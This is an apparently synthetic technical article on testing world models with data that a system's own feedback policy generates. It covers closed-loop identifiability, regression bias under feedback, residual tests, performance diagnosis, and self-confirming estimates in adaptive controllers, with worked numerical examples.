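# Testing a world model on data generated by the system's own actions

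## What feedback does to the data used to check a model

A world model describes how a system's surroundings respond to its actions. Engineers write some world models by hand, from physics or long experience with a plant, and machine-learning systems learn others from recorded data. An equation for how fast a room warms when the boiler runs is a world model, and so is a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after the arm moves. A system's policy, which control engineers call the controller, is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, defines a policy as a map from information to actions and a world model as a map from a situation and an action to possible consequences.

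A system in use runs in a loop: it observes, acts, changes its surroundings and observes again. The data it records are called closed-loop data because each action depends on what the system had just observed. In an open-loop experiment, by contrast, somebody fixes the actions in advance. Working systems mostly produce closed-loop data, and those are usually the only data available for checking whether the world model is still right. Because these data depend on the system's policy as well as on the world, a wrong model can fit them perfectly, and a change in them may come from the system itself.

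### Why a safety proof needs its model checked in use

This matters most where people rely on the model for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real world. The paper shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 percent. Someone also has to estimate ε, and a value measured under one policy may not hold under another.

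Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model, or the relevant parts of it, to be open to monitoring at run time. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) develop such monitoring for machines in which software controls physical motion, such as cars and aircraft. They argue that only measurements taken during operation can show whether the model describes the environment and the actuators faithfully. Their monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model permits the change from one to the other. For example, if the model describes a quantity x that grows at the rate x² + x, a move from 2 to 3 passes and any fall from 2 fails. When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. They derive the check from the same model as the proof, so when a check passes, the proof's guarantee applies to the real machine.

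But a monitor of this kind observes only the moves that occur, and the policy strongly influences which ones do.

### Two models that one controller cannot tell apart

Let a single number x measure how far a system is from where it should be, for instance the temperature of a tank above its set point. At each step

x' = ax + bu + noise,

where x' is the next value of x and u is the action. The number a gives the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step if nobody acts, and b gives the strength of the action. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx, and k is its gain. Substituting the controller into the equation gives

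x' = (a − bk)x + noise.

The action no longer appears in the equation. While k stays fixed, we can estimate only a − bk from the record. A longer record makes that estimate more precise but doesn't let us determine a and b separately.

Suppose the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, so a deviation left alone grows by 20 percent per step. With k = 0.7, each deviation is multiplied by a − bk = 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so it halves at every step. A wrong model with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 gives the same factor, since 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.5. Under this controller, the true and wrong models make the same predictions and therefore the same errors, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. The same is true of every other pair on the line a = 0.5 + 0.7b.

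Then someone lowers the gain to 0.1, perhaps to spare a valve.

| Gain k | True factor (a = 1.2, b = 1) | Wrong model's factor (a = 0.85, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.85 |

At k = 0.1, the true system is unstable because a factor above 1 makes deviations grow without limit. The model, however, predicts a return to the set point, even with the controller switched off. An engineer could use this model to give a valid proof of stability at k = 0.1.

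Control theorists know this problem well in its general form, where the system has many variables and a and b become matrices. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018) note in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* that under one linear feedback, an observer can at best estimate the combined closed-loop matrix, so a controller that refits its model as it runs can fail to reject a wrong estimate. If the wrong model also recommends the gain already in use, it is self-confirming, and nothing in the loop corrects it. An industrial study, *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), uses a simple example to show that parameters an open-loop experiment would determine uniquely may not be recoverable once a controller closes the loop. Whether they are depends on prior knowledge of the system and the controller, and on the freedom to excite the inputs.

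Records at two different values of k are enough to determine both a and b. A record at k = 0.7 gives a − 0.7b = 0.5 and a record at k = 0.1 gives a − 0.1b = 1.1, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. An action taken wholly or partly to get such information is called a probe. A probe that provides the information quickly can destabilize the system. If the noise is normally distributed, then eight steps after k is cut to 0.1, the expected log-likelihood ratio corresponds to odds of about twenty to one in favor of the true pair over the wrong one, but the typical deviation has grown roughly fourfold. Cutting k only to 0.4 keeps the system stable throughout, but reaching the same odds takes nearly a hundred steps.

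### Three changes that look alike in a log

Now let the record itself change. The factor estimated from the log of x rises from 0.5 to 0.8. What happened?

The mechanism, which is the rule that determines the next situation from the present one and the action, may have changed. For example, a might rise from 1.2 to 1.5 while the gain stays at 0.7, making their difference 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. The change is exogenous if the policy did not cause it, as when scale builds up inside a boiler regardless of what the controller does.

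Somebody could also have cut the gain from 0.7 to 0.4, which gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. In that case a and b are unchanged, and only the occupancy (how often each combination of situation and action occurs) has shifted. The standard deviation of x is 44 percent larger than before. Similarly, a delivery robot on a new route meets more stairs, though the stairs behave as they did before.

Another possibility is that the surroundings reacted. In that case, *a* rose to 1.4 in response to the gain falling from 0.7 to 0.6, which gives 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. This mechanism is policy-dependent, usually because people adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. If so, a million safe test miles would be weaker evidence about the next million.

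A log of x alone cannot distinguish between a change of gain, outside wear, and a reaction to the policy. Recording the actions helps, because the ratio of u to x reveals the gain, and an analyst who knows a and b can then check whether a change of gain alone explains the log. Recorded actions do not separate wear from a reaction, however. If a had drifted up to 1.4 for unrelated reasons in the week of the gain cut, the record would be the same as if the surroundings had responded to the cut. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to restore the old gain and wait, because a reaction should fade, perhaps slowly, while wear should remain.

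Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for systems that learn a policy by trial and error in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They split one step of interaction into five parts that can each change, including the transition dynamics (the mechanism) and the way the system carries out its policy. They stress that a mismatch in visited states and actions is not by itself evidence that the environment changed, since an ordinary policy update also produces one. In their own experiments, they know the source of each shift because they introduced it. They leave finding an unknown source from the data alone as an open problem. Policy-induced shift is a useful term for whatever the policy brought about, including both the changed occupancy and the reaction of the surroundings.

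### False alarms and missed errors

A test of a world model can fail by raising an alarm when the model is right (a false alarm) or by staying silent when the model is wrong (a missed error). The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the model is wrong. In every test, adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of failure increases the other. A check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate that runs once a minute produces about fourteen false alarms a day. Operators tire of these and loosen the threshold, which reduces the test's power. Feedback makes both kinds of failure worse, for reasons separate from this tradeoff.

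Suppose the world model is correct and an engineer has calibrated a monitor of the spread of x at k = 0.7. When the gain drops to 0.4, the variance of x more than doubles and the monitor raises a false alarm, although the model predicts each single step as well as before. A monitor that compared each x' with ax + bu would not raise an alarm. Many practical drift detectors track the distribution of incoming data, so any policy update can trigger a false alarm in them.

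The missed error is harder to repair because, at k = 0.7, the wrong model implies exactly the same distribution of data as the true one. Any test therefore raises an alarm equally often whether the model being tested is right or wrong, so a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate has 1 percent power, however many records it uses.

A less complete form of the same failure occurs when the policy rarely visits a region. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example where the policy takes a certain action with a tiny probability, so the region behind that action is nearly absent from the data and errors there barely change the model's average error. In that region, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a state whose true reward is negative. A planner that relies on the model then takes the action every time and enters the region. More data would help here because the rare visits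 add up, unlike in the a − bk example, where no visits are informative.

### Accurate enough to keep a policy, not to change it

The wrong model is still good enough for someone who plans to leave k at 0.7. It correctly predicts the next step, the spread and whether the system is stable, as long as the mechanism doesn't change and x stays in the range where the linear equation holds. For example, an operator who wants to know whether the tank will overheat tonight under the present controller needs only the number 0.5.

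Under a different gain k', the model's factor is off by (b − b̂)(k − k'), where b̂ is the model's value for b. With the numbers above, that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the gap between 1.1 and 0.80. The first term is the model's error in b, which data collected under gain k can't reveal, and the second is the change in gain. If either is zero, the other does no harm, however large it is. Years of accurate forecasts under one controller are therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate under the next.

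A strict test of how far the gain can be changed comes from *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* by van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023), which centers on the principle that data support a conclusion about a system only if the conclusion holds for every system that could have produced them. Under a new gain k', the models on the line a = 0.5 + 0.7b have the factor 0.5 + b(0.7 − k'). If b can be anything, some value of b pushes this factor past 1 unless k' is exactly 0.7, so the data guarantee stability only for the gain already in use. The same group had already proved a matrix version, for data without noise, in *Data informativity* (2019). One of its examples is an unstable system with two state variables, observed for two steps. The data don't identify the system, because they leave two numbers in the model free, but they still guarantee stability for a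 single feedback gain, the one that reproduces the recorded inputs.

Outside knowledge can rule out some of the models on the line. If physics limits b to between 0 and 2, every gain between 0.45 and 1.45 is safe for all the models that remain. The cuts to 0.1 and 0.4 both fall outside this range. The cut to 0.4 would have gone well, but nobody could have known that from the record and the bound on b.

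Delgrange and colleagues instead limit the policy change itself. For every action, the new probability divided by the old must lie between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2, and no action may appear or disappear. With C = 1.2, an action that the system chose 10 percent of the time may rise to at most 12 percent. They prove that under this limit, if the model's errors on the policy's own data are small, an improvement found in the model carries over to reality. The limit suits policies with some randomness. It allows no change to u = −kx, because any other gain picks actions that the old controller never took, which agrees with the answer from the line of models.

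Learned models show the same gap. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network trained on one policy's records can learn to predict the next scene from the present scene and ignore the action. In the paper's training data, an agent pushes a block to a target, so whenever it is far from the block it nearly always moves toward it. The network was then tested on a task where the agent must avoid the block. The physics was the same, and the network had seen each position and each movement before, but not in these combinations, and it failed. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires a useful model to predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

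Feedback can also help. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), agents that keep collecting data while they learn tend to visit regions where their model predicts high reward, and the new data correct the model there. This works when the model is too optimistic. If it wrongly predicts a bad outcome, the policy avoids that region and doesn't collect the data that would show the mistake. The system also has to survive the visits that correct optimistic errors. At k = 0.1, the correcting data come from a tank that is already overheating.

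## A factory process modelled from routine operating data

Refineries and chemical plants run continuously under automatic control, and switching it off for an experiment is expensive or dangerous. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers use as a benchmark, has a heat-producing reactor and is unstable without feedback. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) therefore keeps the controllers running and adds a small two-level random signal to the set-point (the target value) of the purge gas flow. The simulation then introduces one of two disturbances. In one, the cooling water changes temperature, and the cooling loop compensates by moving a valve while the plant's dynamics stay the same. In the other, the plant loses a feed stream, which changes its dynamics substantially. Because the controllers may still hold selected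 variables near their set-points, a chart of those variables can look normal after either disturbance.

Most plants don't get even a small test signal. Kono and Koizumi (2023), in *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process*, report that set-points in continuous plants stay constant for several months at a time. During those months, nearly every valve movement is the controller's reaction to a disturbance. An engineer updating the world model from this record has plenty of data, but its inputs depend on the disturbances.

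### A regression that returns the controller

Take a process whose output y responds at once to its input u:

y = Gu + v.

G is the gain the engineer wants to know, and v is a disturbance that nobody measures, such as a change in the raw material. The controller sets

u = r − Ky,

where r is an outside signal, independent of v. It could be a set-point change or a probe. Solving the two equations together gives

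u = (r − Kv)/(1 + GK) and y = (Gr + v)/(1 + GK).

The disturbance now appears in the input with a minus sign, because the controller pushes against it. An ordinary regression of y on u needs the input and the disturbance to be uncorrelated, and here their covariance is −K var v/(1 + GK). In a long record, the slope of the regression, cov(y, u)/var u, tends to

(G var r − K var v)/(var r + K² var v).

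Let G = 2, K = 0.5 and var v = 1.

| Variance of the outside signal r | Estimate of G (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.90 |

With no outside signal, the estimate is −1/K whatever the true gain is, because the regression has recovered the controller's rule, u = −0.5y, solved for y. An engineer who trusted this estimate would believe that opening the valve lowers the temperature, when it actually raises it, and might reverse the sign of the feedback. At var r = 0.25, the valve seems to have no effect.

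The formula is a weighted average of G, with weight var r, and −1/K, with weight K² var v. *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar average for power grids, where the voltage at a factory's connection and the current the factory draws affect each other. If the only disturbances arise inside the factory, the record gives the electrical behavior of the rest of the grid. If large disturbances, such as a short circuit elsewhere, arrive from outside, it gives approximately the factory's own behavior. Engineers could therefore ignore the feedback when they fitted load models to large faults, but they must account for it when they use the more plentiful records of small fluctuations.

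### When the bias vanishes

In the static example, u and y determine each other in the same instant. Real processes usually have a delay, so let

yₜ = Guₜ₋₁ + vₜ and uₜ = rₜ − Kyₜ.

K must be reduced to 0.25, because at 0.5 the delayed loop would oscillate without settling. Let r again be zero. If v is independent from one step to the next, the earlier input uₜ₋₁ is independent of vₜ, and the regression gives the correct value, 2. If instead a share ρ of the disturbance carries over from each step to the next, with fresh noise added, the estimate is (GK − ρ)/(K(1 − ρGK)), which is 0 at ρ = 0.5 and −2 at ρ = 0.8. As ρ approaches 1, the estimate approaches −4, which is again −1/K, so a slowly drifting disturbance removes the benefit of the delay.

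The remedy is to model the memory of the disturbance along with the plant. Write the process as y = Gu + He, where e is white noise (each value is uncorrelated with all the others) with variance λ, and H is a filter that turns e into the disturbance v. The prediction-error method picks G and H together so as to minimize the squared errors of one-step forecasts. If H is wrong, the estimate of G at frequency ω is off by an amount B(ω). Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives its size:

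|B(ω)|² = |H₀(ω) − H(ω)|² × λ/Φᵤ(ω) × Φᵤᵉ(ω)/Φᵤ(ω).

H₀ is the true noise filter, Φᵤ is the power of the input at that frequency, and Φᵤᵉ is the part of that power that comes from noise through the feedback. The bias is zero if the noise model is correct. It is small at frequencies where the input is strong compared with the noise or where little of the input's power comes from noise through the feedback. The formula requires a stable loop with a delay either in the controller or in both the plant and its model. Without the delay, the regression can be wrong even when the noise model is correct, as in the static example, where the noise is white and H = 1.

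Enqvist demonstrates the effect on 10,000 samples from a first-order process with second-order noise. A model that has the right order for the plant but doesn't include the noise's memory gives a biased response curve. Adding a noise model of the right order makes the estimate accurate. A very flexible model with 150 coefficients, which can approximate any linear plant and its noise, also gives a roughly accurate estimate.

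A correct noise model is not enough if different models make the same predictions from the data. If we fit G and ρ together in the delayed example with r = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the wrong pair G = −2, ρ = −0.5 makes exactly the same forecasts as the true pair G = 2, ρ = 0.5. Data are informative when different models in the class always make different predictions from them, so these data are not informative.

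Persistent excitation is a weaker property that depends only on the input. An input is persistently exciting of order n if the n × n matrix of its autocorrelations, at lags 0 to n − 1, is invertible. A constant input has order 1, a single sine wave has order 2, and white noise has every order. A higher order allows an analyst to fit a more complex model. In the example with two equally good pairs, the input is persistently exciting of every order because the noise keeps moving it, but it always changes together with the output, so it adds no information.

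Li and colleagues state that data are informative if the joint spectrum of input and noise is positive definite at every frequency. This means that at each frequency some of the input has to come from a source other than the noise, which an outside signal provides. They also note that identification isn't feasible with no outside signal and a constant feedback gain, as in the a − bk example. A controller with sufficiently complex dynamics can make it feasible.

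### Three ways to identify a plant inside a loop

The direct method applies the prediction-error fit to u and y as if there were no feedback. It requires no knowledge of the controller, however complicated the controller is. Enqvist notes that no other method is more accurate, provided the model class contains the true plant and the true noise filter.

The indirect method first regresses y on the outside signal r. This is an open-loop problem because r is independent of the disturbance, and in the static example it gives M = G/(1 + GK) = 2/2 = 1. The analyst then uses the known controller to solve for the plant, G = M/(1 − KM) = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Any error in K causes an error in this estimate. If the analyst believes that K is 0.4, the result is 1.67. Such errors are common because real controllers have limits. A valve can't open beyond 100 percent, and most controllers contain extra logic,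 called anti-windup, to handle that limit.

The joint input-output method treats both u and y as responses to r, so it does not use the controller. Regressing y on r gives 1, as before, and regressing u on r gives 1/(1 + GK) = 0.5, so their ratio is 2. In a two-stage variant, the analyst first predicts u from r, which removes the part of u that came from the disturbance, and then regresses y on the predicted u.

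| | Direct | Indirect | Joint input-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals used | u, y | r, y | r, u, y |
| Controller | May be unknown | Known and linear | May be unknown |
| Noise model | Must fit the true noise | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| Random error | Lowest | Usually higher | Usually higher |

The indirect and joint methods do not work when the set-points are constant. The indirect method also requires knowing the control algorithm, which can be a problem in plants that use model predictive control. In this type of control, software simulates the plant some way ahead and picks the inputs with the best predicted result. Kono and Koizumi point out that vendors often keep these algorithms secret.

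Agüero, Goodwin and Van den Hof offer a compromise in *Virtual Closed Loop Identification* for controllers that are only partly known. The analyst picks a simple linear controller as a stand-in for the real one, such as the real controller without its anti-windup logic, and uses it to compute new signals from the recorded u and y. The remaining bias is small at any frequency where either the noise model or the stand-in controller is accurate. In 300 simulated experiments, the direct method was free of bias only when its noise model had the full order of four, whereas their method had little bias even without modelling how the noise was correlated over time.

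Linear feedback moves a plant's poles, which govern how fast deviations die out, but does not change its zeros. Some zeros make an output move the wrong way at first, and these limit how well any controller can perform. In *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures*, Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018) use the invariance of zeros under feedback to compare methods by how accurately they locate zeros of this kind. They also consider adding a signal to the control input, which improves the estimates but disrupts control while the signal is applied.

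### What neural networks add

A neural network can represent plants that no linear model fits, but using one does not remove the correlation between the input and the noise. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) adapt the indirect method to neural networks in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*. Most of the same group extend the work in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026). They build the plant model from a copy of the known controller and a trainable network that is stable whatever its weights. In the indirect version, the network learns to predict y from r, so it learns the response of the whole loop. Connecting this network to the controller copy then gives a model of the plant, even if the plant is unstable.

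They prove that the original controller stabilizes every model built this way, provided the controller itself is stable and small changes in its input cause proportionately small changes in its output. Conversely, every plant that the controller stabilizes can be represented this way. For linear systems with suitable excitation, the estimate converges to the true plant even if the noise model is wrong. For nonlinear systems, a bias remains, though for small noise it shrinks with the square of the noise level.

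Simulations in the 2026 paper show that the stability guarantee implies little about accuracy. In 40 training runs on an unstable plant, an ordinary network trained by the direct method produced a model that the controller failed to stabilize in 25 percent of runs. The new architecture never produced such a model, but when Meroi and colleagues trained it by the direct method, every run gave a stable model of the unstable plant. Only the indirect version of the architecture reliably reproduced the instability.

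The second simulation is of a robot moving in a plane, and a score of 100 means a perfect fit. As the measurement noise rose from 0.1 to 2, the direct version's open-loop score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, and the indirect version's fell from 86.7 to 60.9. With weak excitation and no noise, the direct version scored −28 in open loop, although it had passed the test with the controller running.

Meroi and colleagues also derive a bound on the expected prediction error when data are scarce. The bound applies to new trajectories from the same distribution as the training data, and therefore to trajectories recorded under the same controller and the same kind of excitation.

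### Residual tests under feedback

Engineers usually check a fitted model by its residuals, the one-step forecast errors. If both G and H are right, the residual is the white noise e, so it should be uncorrelated with its own past and with past inputs, since the controller chose those inputs before the noise occurred. A clear correlation with past inputs means that the model missed some of their effects.

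Even a correct model's residual can correlate with later inputs, because the controller reacts to the output, which contains the noise. In the delayed example with G = 2, K = 0.25 and white noise of variance 1, the residual of the true model has zero covariance with every earlier input. Its covariance is −0.25 with the input at the same moment, which the controller computes after seeing the output, and +0.125 with the next input. An analyst who applied the open-loop rule that all these covariances should be zero would reject a correct model. *Adaptive Control*, a textbook by Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), therefore treats validation of models identified in closed loop separately from the open-loop case.

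Passing the test can be very weak evidence that a model is correct. In the static example with r = 0, the data satisfy y = −2u exactly, so the wrong estimate of −2 leaves every residual at zero and no residual test can detect the error. Halving K to 0.25 changes the relation in the data to y = −4u, and the same model then has residuals half as large as the output. The plant and the model are unchanged, so the test result depends on the controller in use.

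Comparing the residuals with the outside signal r gives a better test than comparing them with u, which can't reveal the bias because least squares automatically makes the residuals uncorrelated with u. When var r = 1, the regression gives 1.2 and the residual is 0.4r + 0.8v. Its correlation with r is about 0.45, which a few dozen independent samples would usually reveal. A correct model would leave no correlation with r at any lag, past or future, because the controller doesn't influence r. The test's power comes entirely from r and falls to the false-alarm rate when r stops varying.

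### Has the plant changed, or only the disturbance?

Suppose a predictive controller has worked well for two years, but the product now varies more than it should. The plant may have drifted from the model, which is called model-plant mismatch, or the raw material may have become less uniform. Refitting the model is expensive and helps only in the first case. Mesbah, Bombois and colleagues use a hypothesis test to distinguish between the two causes in *Closed-loop Performance Diagnosis Using Prediction Error Identification* (2011).

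The test uses the set of all plants with which the existing controller would still meet its performance requirement. If the true plant is in the set, the drop in performance comes from the disturbance. If it is outside, a change in the plant has contributed, whether or not the disturbance also changed. The engineer adds a small excitation signal, fits a new model by the direct method with the controller running, and checks whether the model is in the set. The engineer can then estimate the probability that the verdict is wrong by drawing many parameter values from the known approximate error distribution of the fitted parameters and counting how many fall on the other side of the set's boundary.

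In one simulation, Mesbah and colleagues kept the plant the same and changed only the filter that shapes the disturbance. The variance of the output rose from 1.44 to 6.74. With 500 samples and an excitation signal that barely affected the output, the fitted model fell inside the set, and the test correctly identified the disturbance as the cause.

The set may contain plants quite different from the original, so a plant can change and still pass. The test is designed to detect only changes that matter to the present controller, so a pass gives no assurance about the next one. The test also assumes that the plant is linear and that the model class includes both the true plant and the true disturbance. The second assumption is hard to meet here, because an unfamiliar disturbance is one of the two explanations under consideration, and a noise model too simple for it would bias the estimate of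 the plant.

In the later version, *Least costly closed-loop performance diagnosis and plant re-identification* (2015), Mesbah, Bombois and colleagues seek the least disruptive excitation signal that achieves chosen probabilities of correctly diagnosing a plant change or a disturbance change. If the plant has changed, the data from the diagnosis are also used to fit the new model, which makes refitting less disruptive. Bombois, Potters and Mesbah (2014) address the same diagnosis problem for predictive controllers in *Closed-loop performance diagnosis for model predictive control systems*.

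Other methods assume that a mismatch exists. Mesbah and colleagues describe one by Badwe and co-workers that uses partial correlations between residuals and inputs to find which part of a model with many inputs is wrong. It applies once somebody has decided that mismatch is the cause. Tang (2025), in *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch*, computes a bound on the mismatch instead of estimating it exactly, and a cautious controller design can use that bound. Tang recommends inputs that cover all frequencies of interest and assumes noise-free data. A plant at constant set-points doesn't meet these conditions.

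Kono and Koizumi try to update a plant model without using test signals. Plants age over years, while at least one set-point changes every few months for business reasons. They use data from around those changes to estimate a correction to the old model, with a penalty that keeps most coefficients unchanged. They fit the correction to data from one set-point change and choose the strength of the penalty using data from another. On a simulated distillation column, they show that this can correct errors in gain and in delay. They acknowledge that the method may update only part of the model, and they intend it to postpone rather than replace step tests, in which operators deliberately make sudden changes to the inputs.

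### When closed-loop data are better

Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, prove that feedback can be an advantage, not just a nuisance, when the model will be used to design a controller. They measure a model by how much the output under the resulting controller differs from the output under the ideal one. By this measure, the best experiment for a fixed number of samples is run in closed loop.

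The theorem applies when the model class contains the true plant and noise, so that random error is the only error, and the analyst uses the direct method on informative data. The controller design must also depend smoothly on both the plant model and the noise model, at each frequency separately. Several common design methods generally fail this last requirement, including linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, which minimizes a weighted sum of output and input variance.

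The a − bk example shows why feedback can help. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, the gain that minimizes the variance of x is a/b = 1.2. A record made under this gain establishes only that a − 1.2b = 0, but the design needs nothing more, because every model that satisfies this equation gives the same gain of 1.2.

The ideal controller can't be run before the plant is known, so Hjalmarsson and colleagues propose collecting some data in open loop, using them to design a provisional controller, and collecting the rest with that controller running. For the designs they study in detail, they prove that this beats a purely open-loop experiment if the total record is long enough and a large enough share of it is collected in closed loop.

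The simulations used a second-order process with 1,000 samples per experiment. Open-loop data led to a performance loss 14 times as large as data collected in closed loop under the ideal controller, and 74 times as large when the excitation signal was weaker. These ratios overstate the advantage of closed-loop data, because feedback also made the input variance about 9 and 54 times larger in the two cases. With equal input variance, the improvement was still more than 50 percent. The two-stage experiment did almost as well as the ideal one for most ways of dividing the samples between the stages. But when the open-loop stage was too short, some provisional controllers made the process unstable, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

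Agüero and colleagues cite a related result for a general class of linear systems: if the power of the output is limited, the best experiment is necessarily in closed loop. This suits a factory, where variation in the product costs money.

This is consistent with the bias formula, which describes what happens when the noise model is wrong, a case the theorem excludes. It also does not make routine records at constant set-points informative. Data that are ideal for one design may be poor for another.

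## An adaptive controller and a central bank that confirm their own wrong models

In a factory, engineers usually fit the model while the controller stays fixed. An adaptive controller fits the model itself while it runs. After each step, it finds the model that makes all its data so far most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate), then takes the action that would be best if that model were true.

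Petr Mandl asked in 1974 when this procedure finds the true model. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, restate his identifiability condition, which requires any two different models in the class to predict different outcomes for every action in every situation. If that holds and the class contains the true model, the estimate converges to it and the controller's long-run reward is the best attainable. The condition is severe because a single agreement between two models violates it. The true and wrong models of the tank violate it because they agree about u = −0.7x, even though they disagree about almost every other action.

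Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1979 how much survives without the condition. The limiting model q need only satisfy

q(y | x, π(x)) = p(y | x, π(x)) for all situations x and y,

where p is the true model, y is the next situation and π is the policy that would be best if q were true. In other words, q must be right about the actions its own policy takes. It can be wrong about all the others.

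### A risky action that fails once

Suppose a controller can choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action succeeds half the time, and this figure is built into the controller. The risky action succeeds 80 percent of the time. The controller has two candidate models of the risky action, the correct one and one that puts its success rate at 30 percent. It starts with the risky action.

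The first trial has a 20 percent chance of failing under the true model and a 70 percent chance under the rival. If it fails, the controller adopts the rival and switches to the safe action. Both models give the safe action the same success rate, so every later outcome multiplies both likelihoods by the same number. The likelihood ratio of the true model to the rival therefore stays at 2 to 7, and the controller keeps choosing the safe action forever.

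A success followed by a failure has the same effect, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 is less than 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Counting all such sequences, the probability of ending up with the safe action is about 41 percent. The record then contains a few risky trials and a growing number of safe ones, all of which the rival model predicts correctly.

A more patient controller would try the risky action more times to learn about it. But if it discounts future rewards at all, a long enough run of bad luck will make it stop trying that action.

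### Correcting an error that runs one way

If the figures were swapped to make the rival model the optimistic one, failures of the risky action would soon refute it, so only the pessimistic error lasts.

P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proved in 1982 that this holds generally. Write R(θ, π) for the long-run reward of policy π in model θ, and V(θ) for the best reward any policy can get in that model. The limiting model q agrees with the truth about everything π does, so

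V(q) = R(q, π) = R(p, π) ≤ V(p).

The limiting model never promises more than the truth can deliver. In the example it promises 0.5, and the truth can deliver 0.8.

Their remedy, reward-biased maximum likelihood, favors models that promise more. Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, set it out step by step. The controller picks the model θ with the largest value of

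V(θ)^α(t) × (likelihood of the record under θ),

where the exponent α(t) grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps t. After one risky failure the true model scores 0.8^α × 0.2 and the rival scores 0.5^α × 0.7, so the true model wins once α passes about 2.67. If α(t) is the natural logarithm of t, this happens at step 15, and the controller tries the risky action again.

Both conditions on α are necessary for the argument. Because α grows without limit, early bad luck can't permanently rule out a better model, and the limit satisfies V(q) ≥ V(p). Because α grows more slowly than t, the data eventually outweigh the bias, so the limiting model still matches the truth on the actions taken and V(q) ≤ V(p) holds as before. Therefore V(q) = V(p), and the policy is optimal. The model may still be wrong about actions the policy has dropped, and those errors carry over if someone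 later gives the system a different task.

The retries lose reward when the pessimistic model is right. If the risky action really succeeds 30 percent of the time, the controller with α(t) = ln t takes it about a dozen times in the first million steps, losing 0.2 successes each time on average. Mete and colleagues prove that in general finite problems, the total reward lost compared with a controller that had the true model from the start also grows only with the logarithm of time. Their proof requires a bias large enough relative to the gap between the best and second-best policies, and in practice nobody would know that gap beforehand.

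### Optimism in a learned world model

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, fits a neural-network world model to its recorded experience and trains its policy on trajectories that the network simulates. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues point out in *Optimistic World Models* (2026) that DreamerV3, like the adaptive controller, separates fitting the model from optimizing the policy and can get stuck in the same way. They add a term to the network's training that makes simulated transitions more probable when they lead to better-than-expected rewards, and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Training on one game took 138 minutes with the new term and 115 without it.

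Atari100K is a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play allowed in each. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100. The average score rose from 97 to 153, but two games account for all but about one point of that gain. In *Up N Down*, the median score more than tripled. In *Krull*, the mean doubled while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very high scores produced the gain. The higher average is therefore weak evidence that exploration improved in most games.

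Games with rare rewards are a more direct test, since a system that doesn't explore finds nothing to learn from. After 40 million steps, the optimistic version had nearly twice DreamerV3's mean score on *Private Eye*. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it matched DreamerV3's score with less data. In the short benchmark, neither version scored on *Freeway*. Adding the same term to another system, STORM, raised its score on that game from 0 to 6.4, compared with a human score of 30.

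The bias has to be mild. A weight of 0.0001 worked, and 0.1 led to poor results in a control task. The convergence proof doesn't cover the experiments, because they keep the weight constant and the proof requires it to shrink over time in the version of the formula they use. Training this way deliberately makes the network's predictions too optimistic. That may help a system explore a video game, but a safety proof would need a model fitted without the bias.

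### The inflation that a central bank thinks it needs

Economists found the same problem in public policy. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) describe a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone's action is the best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything they observe while acting this way. Beliefs about actions that nobody takes can still be false, and Fudenberg and Levine call these false beliefs superstitions.

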